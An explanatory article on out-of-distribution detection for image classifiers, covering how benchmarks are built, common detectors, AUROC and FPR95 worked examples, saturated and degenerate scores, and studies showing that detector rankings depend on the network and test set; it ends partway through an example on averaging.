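# Benchmark saturation and degenerate scores in out-of-distribution detection for neural networks

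## How out-of-distribution detection is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. It is needed because a classifier with ten labels returns one of them for any picture, even if none of them fits. A common test case pairs CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and automobiles, with SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a house number to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which assigned one of its ten classes a probability of 0.99. The top probability for an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph was 1.0, so the two probabilities alone would give a user no reason to distrust the answer for the house number.

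An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution or belongs to one of the training classes. All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). In most image benchmarks, OOD images show no object from any training class. A detector computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. In the formulas and examples below, a higher score always means a more unusual input, though many papers use the opposite convention.

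*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two uses for OOD detection: a food classifier that should refuse to name the dish in a selfie, and a driving system that should hand control to a person when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data. No dataset contains every possible OOD input, so the tester has to pick some, and the resulting score describes the detector's performance on those inputs. Any claim that the score applies to other OOD inputs needs a separate argument in each case.

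### Neighbouring tasks

Several fields pursue nearly the same goal under other names, and the names overlap. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, can illustrate the differences. Anomaly detection treats normal data as a single class, such as the digit 3, and flags everything else. It also covers flaws in otherwise normal objects, such as damaged parts in factory camera images. Novelty detection can start from several classes. For example, a model trained on the digits 0 to 5 must flag 6 to 9, but doesn't have to tell a 2 from a 4. Open-set recognition uses the same split but also requires the model to identify the known digits correctly.

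OOD detection for classifiers has the same two goals as open-set recognition, and Yang and colleagues treat them as one problem tested in different ways. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset by class and discourage extra training data, while researchers in OOD detection test on other datasets and sometimes train on them too.

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, draw one of these distinctions differently. They use "anomaly detection" only when the training data has not been cleaned and may include some abnormal examples; the other tasks assume clean data. The difference matters because many detectors estimate what is normal from a fit set, which supposedly contains only ID inputs.

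### Two ways to build a benchmark

A tester can hold out some of a dataset's classes, for example by using six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as in-distribution data and the other four as out-of-distribution data. All the images then come from the same collection and have the same size and processing. Each new split needs a new classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used test platform, that splitting a dataset also shrinks the problem, so the result represents real use less well.

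The approach that takes less compute uses one whole dataset as ID and another, with no classes in common, as OOD, because the same classifier can be tested on any number of OOD datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) used both approaches in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. For OOD detection, they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against six other datasets. For open-set recognition, their settings included training on four CIFAR-10 classes and testing against 10 or 50 classes from the related dataset CIFAR-100.

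Two datasets paired for a test usually differ by both semantic shift and covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in what an input depicts, so that no training label fits it, as when a detector trained on photographs of dogs is given a house number. Covariate shift is a change in how an input looks or was recorded that leaves its label unchanged, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. House numbers and dog photographs also differ in framing, sharpness and background, so it is unclear from a high score which kind of difference the detector picked up.

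The formal definitions of covariate shift and semantic shift are not fully settled. Wang and colleagues write P(X) for the distribution of inputs and P(C|X) for the distribution of labels given an input. They define covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(C|X) stays the same, and semantic shift as a change in P(C|X) while P(X) stays the same. But Yang and colleagues note that a change in the set of labels also changes the inputs. The house number is an example, since nothing like it occurs in CIFAR-10. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) more simply equates semantic shift with classes absent from training, which fits how benchmarks are built.

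Builders of OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly choose a list of outside labels and then draw images from a pool unrelated to ImageNet's validation set. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that images from elsewhere may carry a covariate shift that a detector can exploit. They looked for OOD images inside the validation set, among pictures that had been mislabeled during ImageNet's construction. Of 2,597 candidates that earlier annotators had not assigned to any class, they confirmed 655 as OOD, found that 962 did show an ImageNet class, and left 980 undecided. Even when people inspect every image, it is hard to establish that an image shows no object from any of a thousand classes.

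### Four detectors

Most comparisons include some version of four basic detectors. All four are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p(c|x) by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The layer before the last produces a longer vector, the features.

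The simplest detector reads off the largest probability and subtracts it from one:

```
s(x) = 1 − max_c p(c|x)
```

It gives 0.01 for the house number above and, to two decimals, 0.00 for the photograph. The energy score uses the logits before the softmax has normalised them:

```
s(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i(x) / T)
```

T is a temperature, set to 1 here. The score is roughly the negative of the largest logit, so it is low when at least one class has a large logit. Liu and colleagues flip its sign before applying a threshold, whereas *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant diseases, leaves the sign unchanged. The energy was −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number, a clear gap, while their softmax scores were almost the same.

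With T = 1, the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the house number, the logarithm of 0.99 is about −0.01, so the largest logit must have been about 7.10; for the photograph, it was about 11.19. Adding the largest logit to each energy cancels nearly all of the 4.08 gap between them, which is why the two probabilities are so close. The top probability depends on how far the largest logit is above the others, so it loses information about how strongly the network responded overall.

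The other two detectors use features and need a fit set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. They compute a mean μ_c for every class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, and measure the Mahalanobis distance (in squared form) to the nearest mean:

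```
s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)
```

Here f(x) is the feature vector. The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where members of a class vary little. The nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. It scales every feature vector to length one, giving z(x), and takes the distance to the k-th closest vector z_(k) in the training set:

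```
s(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖
```

The scaling removes the length of the feature vector. Wang and colleagues found that ID images tend to produce longer feature vectors than OOD images, and they suspect that energy does well on many test sets because it responds to that length. The two detectors can therefore classify the same image differently for reasons that have little to do with what it depicts.

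### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Two numbers summarise a detector's performance on a test set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

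Suppose a detector gives these (invented) scores to three CIFAR-10 photographs and three house numbers:

| Input | Status | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | ID | 0.1 |
| Truck | ID | 0.2 |
| Blurred frog | ID | 0.6 |
| House number A | OOD | 0.4 |
| House number B | OOD | 0.7 |
| House number C | OOD | 0.9 |

There are nine pairs of one OOD and one ID input. House numbers B and C score higher than all three photographs, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. House number A scores higher than the dog and the truck but not the frog, which gives two more. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the photographs. Two of the three would be only 67%, so the threshold must be 0.6 to accept them all. House number A scores below 0.6 and is accepted too, so FPR95 is 1/3, or 33%.

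If the frog is blurrier still and scores 0.95, each house number outscores only the dog and the truck, so AUROC drops to 6/9, or about 0.67. The threshold has to rise to 0.95, which lets in every house number, so FPR95 jumps to 100%. A single ID input could not have this effect among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, but FPR95 still depends on the most unusual-looking few per cent of the ID data, while AUROC averages over all of it.

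FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently on real data. Liu and colleagues compared energy with the softmax score using CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN as the OOD dataset, the same pairing as in their example. Energy cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6%, but its AUROC was slightly worse, at 0.910 against 0.919. The choice between the two detectors depends on whether a fixed acceptance rate for ID inputs matters in the intended use, which cannot be determined from the single pair of images that seemed to favour energy.

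### Where the standard pairings came from

The simplest of the four detectors and much of the testing routine come from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used photographs of scenes and random noise as OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For MNIST, they used handwritten characters, typeface letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and noise. They chose AUROC because it needs no threshold, and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. They offered a rough grading scale for AUROC, from "excellent" above 0.9 to "fail" below 0.6, but called it debatable.

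Their softmax baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on the image pairings, but lower on text. It reached 0.75 with five held-out topics from a collection of newsgroup messages, and 0.61 when they ran a grammar tagger for *Wall Street Journal* text on weblogs, which they noted were unusually close to the training data. So the paper that established the practice already showed that the score depends on the choice of OOD data. Later work on images mostly adopted the easier format of testing one dataset against another.

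Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the noise and the CIFAR classifiers and added image sets that became standard in later tests. They cropped or shrank pictures from TinyImageNet (a small subset of ImageNet) and LSUN (scenes) to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels, and shrank those from iSUN (more scenes). They also reported the false positive rate when 95% of ID images are accepted (FPR95). Their detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a large temperature and changes each pixel slightly to raise the top probability, which tends to rise more for ID images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped TinyImageNet as OOD, ODIN's FPR95 was 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for the baseline. They had tuned the temperature and the size of the pixel change on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set.

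Papers often reuse test sets from earlier work. Lee and colleagues tested on SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN. Liu and colleagues used six sets: SVHN, Textures (close-ups of surfaces), Places365 (scenes), iSUN, and LSUN both cropped and resized. Wang and colleagues used the same six in 2024. But Zhang and colleagues charted the settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern; familiar sets recur, but in new combinations. For their own platform, they left out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images because visible artefacts made detection trivial.

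### Near and far

Zhang and colleagues also sort test sets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which do not. The table lists their groups for two ID datasets.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Basis of the grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | What the images show |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Difficulty in experiments |

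The last column matters when comparing near-OOD and far-OOD results. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, so there is no obvious way to say which other classes are "near" them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD sets for ImageNet by how hard they had proved to detect, so near-OOD detection is harder on ImageNet partly by definition. When sets are grouped by content, the near ones are not always harder. With CIFAR-100 as ID, their softmax baseline had an average AUROC of 0.80 on the near sets and 0.78 on the far ones. A detector's score on one group also does not always predict its score on the other. With the same ImageNet network, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on Textures and 0.49 on SSB-hard.

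The platform also tests detectors under covariate shift. In its "full-spectrum" tests, corrupted, stylised and re-collected pictures of ImageNet classes count as ID, since a person would still call a drawing of a dog a dog. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors falls by more than ten points out of a hundred in these tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detectors tend to flag familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. Yang and colleagues mention medical images, where a cautious system might rightly refuse anything that differs from its training data.

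### Saturated benchmarks and degenerate scores

A benchmark is saturated when leading detectors score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it is given images from an extra set of outliers. Wang and colleagues describe its results on the standard CIFAR-10 sets as often nearly saturating. Liu and colleagues found that it averaged an AUROC of 0.983 over the six sets, while their energy-based training averaged 0.989, which leaves little room for a third method to stand out. The two methods still differed clearly in FPR95, at 8.5% and 3.3%, so a test set can be nearly saturated on one metric before it is on another. Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure's performance did not carry over well to larger benchmarks, and they attributed its earlier success largely to overlap between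 the extra outliers and the test images, though saturated scores may reflect real skill in other cases.

A degenerate score is a perfect, chance-level or below-chance result that comes from a collapsed model or from how the test or metric is constructed, rather than from how well the method performs the intended task.

Random noise can produce a perfect score. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on Gaussian noise images, in which every pixel value is an independent random draw. On one network, ODIN separated these images from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of 0.0%, while the plain softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.995. Because the noise images contain no edges, surfaces or objects, a detector can tell them from photographs without being able to notice an unfamiliar object, so the perfect score is not evidence of that ability.

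A value of exactly 0.5 can come from a collapsed model. Deep SVDD, a method for one-class problems, trains a network to place normal inputs close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. Salehi and colleagues report that after many training epochs the network maps every input, normal or abnormal, to a single point. All distances are then equal, so every pair is a tie. In the six-input example, each of the nine pairs would count as one half, giving a value of 0.5 whatever the OOD images were.

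Below-chance scores are often the most informative, although they look like the worst failures. RankFeat is a post-hoc detector that removes one dominant component from a network's features before scoring. In the ImageNet-1k tests of Zhang and colleagues, it scored 0.40 on iNaturalist, a set of 10,000 pictures of plants. A detector with an uninformative output would have scored very close to 0.5 on so many images, so RankFeat did respond to some difference between the two datasets, but it ranked them in reverse. Reversing the sign of its output would raise this score to 0.60 but lower its score on Textures from 0.71 to 0.29, and a user who does not know which kind of OOD input to expect cannot tell which sign to use.

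## The same detectors on easy and hard test sets

RankFeat's scores of 0.40 and 0.71 come from one network and two test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues made a wider comparison when they introduced Fi-ImageNet-1k, running 21 post-hoc detectors on 15 sets of OOD images with the same network. Even with the best detector for each set, the share of OOD images that passed as ID ranged from 1.2% to 65.0% across the sets.

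### Images that had passed as ImageNet classes

The 2,597 candidate images for Fi-ImageNet-1k came from ReImageNet, an earlier project that re-annotated all 50,000 images in ImageNet-1k's validation set. Its annotators had marked 474 of the candidates as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain, but had not said what the pictures showed.

For Fi-ImageNet-1k, two annotators who knew the thousand classes well judged each candidate image independently. They had its original label, the results of a reverse image search, and a description from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They also compared the image with the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model placed closest to it and with those that ReImageNet's annotators had often substituted for the original label. An image counted as OOD only if it showed no object from any ImageNet class and the annotators could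 name what it showed. When the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

With the extra evidence, 197 (42%) of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside ImageNet turned out to contain an ImageNet object. The 655 images confirmed as OOD show 522 different things. In 358 of these images, the object is a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. The others resemble the labelled class in texture, shape or setting, such as a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

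These images are unrepresentative of what a classifier would meet in use. Human checkers approved ImageNet's labels when the dataset was built, so an OOD image could enter the validation set only if it had misled them. A high error rate on such images is therefore expected, and it doesn't measure how often a detector would fail on ordinary unfamiliar inputs. It is better evidence on the narrower question of whether a detector flags a near relative of a known class when both pictures came through the same collection process. Rozumnyi and colleagues add that the shared origin reduces but does not eliminate differences in style and resolution.

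### One network on fifteen test sets

The main comparison uses EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers in the main experiments. This large network first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, then trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger relative of ImageNet-1k, and finally on ImageNet-1k itself. The table shows nine of the 15 test sets and adds results for ResNet-50, an older and smaller network trained only on ImageNet-1k. Each number is the best result from any of the 21 detectors for that test set, network and metric.

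| OOD test set | Images | EVA02-L, FPR95 | EVA02-L, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 | 31.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 0.988 | 44.9% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.958 | 69.2% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | 0.941 | 33.7% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 0.927 | 73.1% |
| Species | 10,000 | 40.2% | 0.884 | 63.7% |
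| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 0.833 | 63.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 | 80.2% |

The plant set is saturated for EVA02-L, since an AUROC of 0.998 leaves almost no room for a better detector. It isn't saturated for ResNet-50, which accepted nearly a third of the plants as in-distribution. Switching from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L lowered FPR95 by 30 points on the plants and by 43 on NINCO, but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Someone who tested only on the plants would conclude that the larger network had nearly solved the problem, even though its detector still failed most of the time on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

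The order of difficulty also depends on the network. Textures is the second-easiest of the nine sets for ResNet-50 but the fifth-easiest for EVA02-L. ImageNet-O ranks as easier for EVA02-L than for ResNet-50. It consists of ImageNet-21k images chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently but mistakenly assigned them to an ImageNet-1k class. EVA02-L did much better on these images, though it had also trained on ImageNet-21k.

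The hardest set sometimes depends on the metric. On EVA02-L, IN1k-OOD has a slightly lower AUROC than Fi-ImageNet-1k (0.833 against 0.842), but its FPR95 is 17 points better. On the other seven classifiers, Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest set by both metrics. The two older sets just above it in the table are difficult partly because some of their images contain ImageNet objects. In a sample of 172 Species images that annotators had confirmed were free of such objects, FPR95 was 15.1%, compared with 40.2% on the full set.

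Each figure uses the best detector for that set, so it overstates the performance a user could expect, since picking that detector requires knowing which test images are OOD. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L, the worst of the 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 87.2%, not far from the 95% that random scores would give.

The small size of Fi-ImageNet-1k matters for some conclusions and not for others. If each OOD image has a probability p of passing the threshold, the standard error of FPR95 on n images is:

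```
√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.65 × 0.35 / 655 ) ≈ 0.019
```

That is about 1.9 percentage points, far less than the 17-point gap to the next-hardest set. Rozumnyi and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other 14 sets. The subsets' average FPR95 stayed within 0.13 points of the full set's value, so small samples don't make a test set look harder on average. But they do make it hard to tell which detector is best. On all eight classifiers, the top two detectors were within three points of each other on Fi-ImageNet-1k, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

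### What the correct labels change

A second experiment in the same paper tried to find out whether the networks lack the information needed to recognise these images, or whether the detectors fail to use it. It used eight vision-language models, which place images and short texts in a common space, so that a picture of a weasel lies close to the word "weasel". Such a model can classify an image by comparing it with the thousand class names. It can also compare the image with names of things outside ImageNet, and a method called NegLabel uses this to detect OOD inputs. NegLabel's anomaly score is:

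```
I(x) = Σ_c exp( cos(x, t_c) / 0.01 )      over the ImageNet class names t_c
N(x) = Σ_m exp( cos(x, n_m) / 0.01 )      over the outside names n_m

s(x) = N(x) / ( I(x) + N(x) )
```

Here cos is the cosine similarity between an image and a text. Dividing by 0.01 makes the score very sensitive to small differences in similarity. As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.15 to "harbour", the closest outside name. "Harbour" then has e⁻¹⁵ times the weight of "weasel", so the anomaly score is practically zero. If someone adds "tayra" to the outside names, with a similarity of 0.33, it has e³ or about 20 times the weight of "weasel", and the score rises to 20/21, or 0.95, although the image and the network are the same.

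The experiment compared several ways of choosing the outside names. One took 5,000 entries from WordNet, a lexical database, and selected those least similar to the ImageNet classes. Another used GPT-5.4 to list 20 near relatives of each class, which gave about 19,600 names. The last used the 522 correct labels of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the eight models. Its first row uses a softmax score over the ImageNet names alone.

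| Outside names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 60.9% | 41.8% |
| WordNet entries | 74.6% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Near relatives from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| WordNet entries and near relatives | 58.8% | 40.7% | 5.2% |
| Correct labels of the OOD images | 13.8% | 5.3% | not tested |

With the correct labels, five of the eight models had an FPR95 below 10% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the best reached 6.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models already represent the difference between, for example, a tayra and a weasel, but need a list of names that includes "tayra". Their results on other sets support this. Given correct labels, the models averaged 16.1% over the older sets for which labels exist, so Fi-ImageNet-1k went from the hardest set to slightly easier than average. Much of its difficulty therefore comes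 from the detectors not being given the right alternatives to consider.

However, giving a model the correct labels changes the task from detecting that an image fits none of the known classes to choosing among about 1,500 names, one of which is right. Users don't have the labels of future OOD inputs. The experiment also doesn't directly test EVA02-L or ResNet-50, which have no text encoder, and the vision-language models' pretraining data may have included captioned images of tayras. So 13.8% is a bound on what better lists of names could achieve with these models, and the best list that didn't use the correct labels was still 45 points away from it.

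The right list also depends on the test set. WordNet's distant entries were enough to detect almost all the plants but hardly helped on Fi-ImageNet-1k. GPT-5.4's list of near relatives helped on Fi-ImageNet-1k but did little for the plants, because a plant from outside ImageNet is usually not a near relative of any ImageNet class.

### No detector wins everywhere

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They found that none was inherently better than the others, although each had looked like an advance on the pairs in its own paper. Two years later, the OpenOOD v1.5 results showed the same pattern on a larger scale. For instance, the Mahalanobis detector did well on Textures but no better than chance on SSB-hard.

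Both comparisons left open how much depends on the network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, held its architecture fixed and varied how it learned. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all with ImageNet as training data. Some had trained on adversarial examples (images altered to cause mistakes), others with different kinds of image augmentation, with self-supervised pretraining, or with recent recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy. None had trained for OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues then ran 21 post-hoc detectors, only partly the same as those in the Fi-ImageNet-1k study, on eight test sets in four categories:

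| Category | Test sets |
|---|---|
| Near-OOD | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far-OOD | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| Extreme | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) |
| Synthetic | NINCO's artificial unit tests |

Earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers are also better at OOD detection. But many of those studies compared different architectures, so a larger network could have been better at both tasks for other reasons. Among the 56 ResNet-50s, AUROC tends to increase with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation is −0.08. Over the whole range it is 0.04, which alone would wrongly suggest that AUROC is unrelated to accuracy at every level.

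Three of the networks illustrate how average AUROC varied with accuracy. One trained on adversarial examples classified 62.9% of ImageNet images correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.80 over all detectors and test sets. Another, trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 0.90. The most accurate of the 56 networks, at 80.9%, was trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2 and had an average AUROC of 0.74.

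The rise is better supported than the fall, although the adversarially trained networks account for most of it. The correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so the results don't show that every gain in accuracy beyond 76% harms detection, only that some popular ways of making a classifier more accurate come with much worse detection. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, a newer type of architecture, and found that they were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection.

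### Why training changes the ranking

Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of four networks to see what the newer training recipes do. The first network used the original recipe. The second trained with MixUp, which averages pairs of images and their labels, and the third with CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another. The fourth used the TorchVision 2 recipe, which combines both with other regularisation. From the first network to the last, the features spread out less, their vectors became shorter, and more of their entries were close to zero. A network trained on blended images and labels tends to respond less strongly, even to familiar objects, so the strength of its response is a weaker sign of whether an object is familiar.

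The table shows the consequences for two detectors on the iNaturalist plants. One uses only the largest logit, and the other, ReAct, caps unusually high activations before computing an energy score.

| Training recipe | Largest logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct is clearly better with the first three recipes and clearly worse with the fourth. It relies on OOD images producing lower but more variable activations than ID images, a pattern that fades as the features become compressed. On the same supposedly easy set of plant images, FPR95 was 1.2% with EVA02-L and a suitable detector, but 88.6% with TorchVision 2 and ReAct. A label such as "easy" or "far-OOD" therefore applies to a test set only for a particular range of networks and detectors.

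An analysis of variance measures such effects by dividing the variation among all the AUROC scores into shares due to the network, the detector, the category of the test set, and their interactions. An interaction between network and detector means that one detector's advantage over another depends on the network, as it does for ReAct in the table above.

| Source of differences in AUROC | All four categories | Near-OOD left out |
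|---|---|---|
| Category of the test set | 34% | 7% |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21% | 34% |
| Network alone | 10% | 17% |
| Detector alone | 7% | 10% |
| Other interactions | 17% | 22% |
| Unexplained | 11% | 11% |

The choice of detector alone, which most papers compare, explains 7% of the differences. The category of the test set explains almost five times as much, and the interaction between network and detector three times as much. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, the share explained by category dropped to 7%, while the share explained by the interaction rose to about a third (33.4% in their text, 33.9% in their table). The category's share stayed above 30% when they left out any one of the other three categories instead. So the large effect of the test set comes mainly from the difference between near-OOD images, on which nearly all detectors do poorly,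 and the other categories.

A different selection of test sets and networks would change these shares. The effect of leaving out near-OOD still matters in practice, because a set that is hard for every detector can hide differences between them, much as a saturated set can. The 56 networks often varied most on the extreme and synthetic images, which a person could easily tell from photographs. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layer of a network discards the simple visual properties that would distinguish such images. GRAM, a detector that also uses earlier layers, was unusually steady on them.

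SCALE had the best average rank over all 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely. GRAM, which dates from 2020, averaged 6.5 and varied less. SCALE and ReAct were at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, which their developers had probably used to tune them. The study also tuned detectors with adjustable settings on a held-out mixture of ID and OOD images, so their results depend on having some OOD data, which a user may not have.

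### The familiar images matter too

The ID images in a test can also change how detectors rank. Krumpl and colleagues scored detectors separately against ID images that the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The table gives the average AUROC for three detectors. Because AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, the value for a mixed ID set is the average of the two columns, weighted by each group's share of the ID images. The last column gives this weighted average for a network that misclassifies a quarter of its ID images.

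| Detector | Against correctly classified ID | Against misclassified ID | One quarter misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.850 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.878 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The softmax baseline is the best of the three against correctly classified images but the worst in the mixed set. The network often gives a low top probability to images it misclassifies, so the baseline flags many of these ID images along with the OOD ones. This may help a system that should hand difficult cases to a person, but a high score for flagging its own errors isn't evidence that it recognises unfamiliar classes.

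### Whether the rankings can be predicted

If the best detector depends on the network and the test set, that dependence may be regular enough to be useful. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the architecture, training method and ID dataset together. Their main networks were VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They ran 22 detectors with four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. To avoid the effect in the last table, they compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images.

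They also replaced the usual near and far groups with near, mid and far. They assigned six OOD sets to these groups by measuring how far each lay from a given ID dataset in the feature space of CLIP, a vision-language model. A set's group can therefore change with the ID dataset, as with SVHN, which is mid for CIFAR-10 and far for TinyImageNet. Their main measure was the area under a curve that tracks how many errors a system lets through as it accepts more inputs. They used statistical tests on ranks to find the group of detectors that could not be told apart from the best, rather than naming one winner.

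| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, largest logit | Energy, CTM, fDBD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Vision transformer | No consistent winner | Kernel PCA error | pNML, residual, ViM |

On VGG-13, the leading detectors for near-OOD data use the logits. As the OOD data become more distant, detectors that use the geometry of the features take the lead. CTM compares a feature vector with the typical vector of each class, and fDBD measures how far it lies from the boundaries between classes. The transformer shows no such progression. Its best detector on mid-OOD data is kernel PCA error, which measures how badly a compressed description of the training features reproduces a new feature vector. A two-way split merges the mid and far groups and so obscures these differences. With CIFAR-100 and the transformer, eight detectors tied for the lead on far-OOD data under the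 two-way split, whereas the finer split had one leader for mid and two for far.

The size of the ID dataset also matters. Mahalanobis++, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that first scales all feature vectors to the same length, beat the original in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 with CIFAR-sized data. It rarely reached the leading group there, so those results alone would give little reason to recommend it. In a further test on ImageNet networks, however, it ranked first most often. This fits the Fi-ImageNet-1k results, where Mahalanobis++ or a closely related detector had the lowest FPR95 on six of eight classifiers.

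Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict the leading detectors for a network without any OOD data. They described each network by eight measurements of its last layer, such as how evenly the class means are spread out and how well they line up with the classifier's weights. They fitted a simple statistical model on the VGG-13 networks to relate these measurements to which detectors do well, then used it to produce a shortlist for each ResNet-18 network. They judged each shortlist by how far its best detector fell short of the best of all 22.

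| Choice of detectors | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTM for every network | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Lower is better, and CTM was the strongest single detector for all networks. The predicted shortlist reduced the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with CTM. But it contained about eight of the 22 detectors, and its result was that of the best of the eight, which a user without OOD data couldn't identify. A random shortlist had the same advantage and achieved more than half of the reduction in every group. The predicted shortlists still beat the random ones throughout, so the measurements do help.

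Predicted shortlists of detectors helped much less when the networks were not closely related. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well. The rankings follow a pattern, but so far prediction works only from one small convolutional network to another, and even there it only narrows the choice of detector.

### How an average decides a ranking

Papers usually summarise results on several test sets by averaging them, and the average depends on which sets are included. Suppose two detectors have these (invented) AUROC values on four easy sets and one hard set:

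| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four easy sets | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Hard set | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Average over all five sets | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Average over two easy sets and the hard set | 0.897 | 0.903 |

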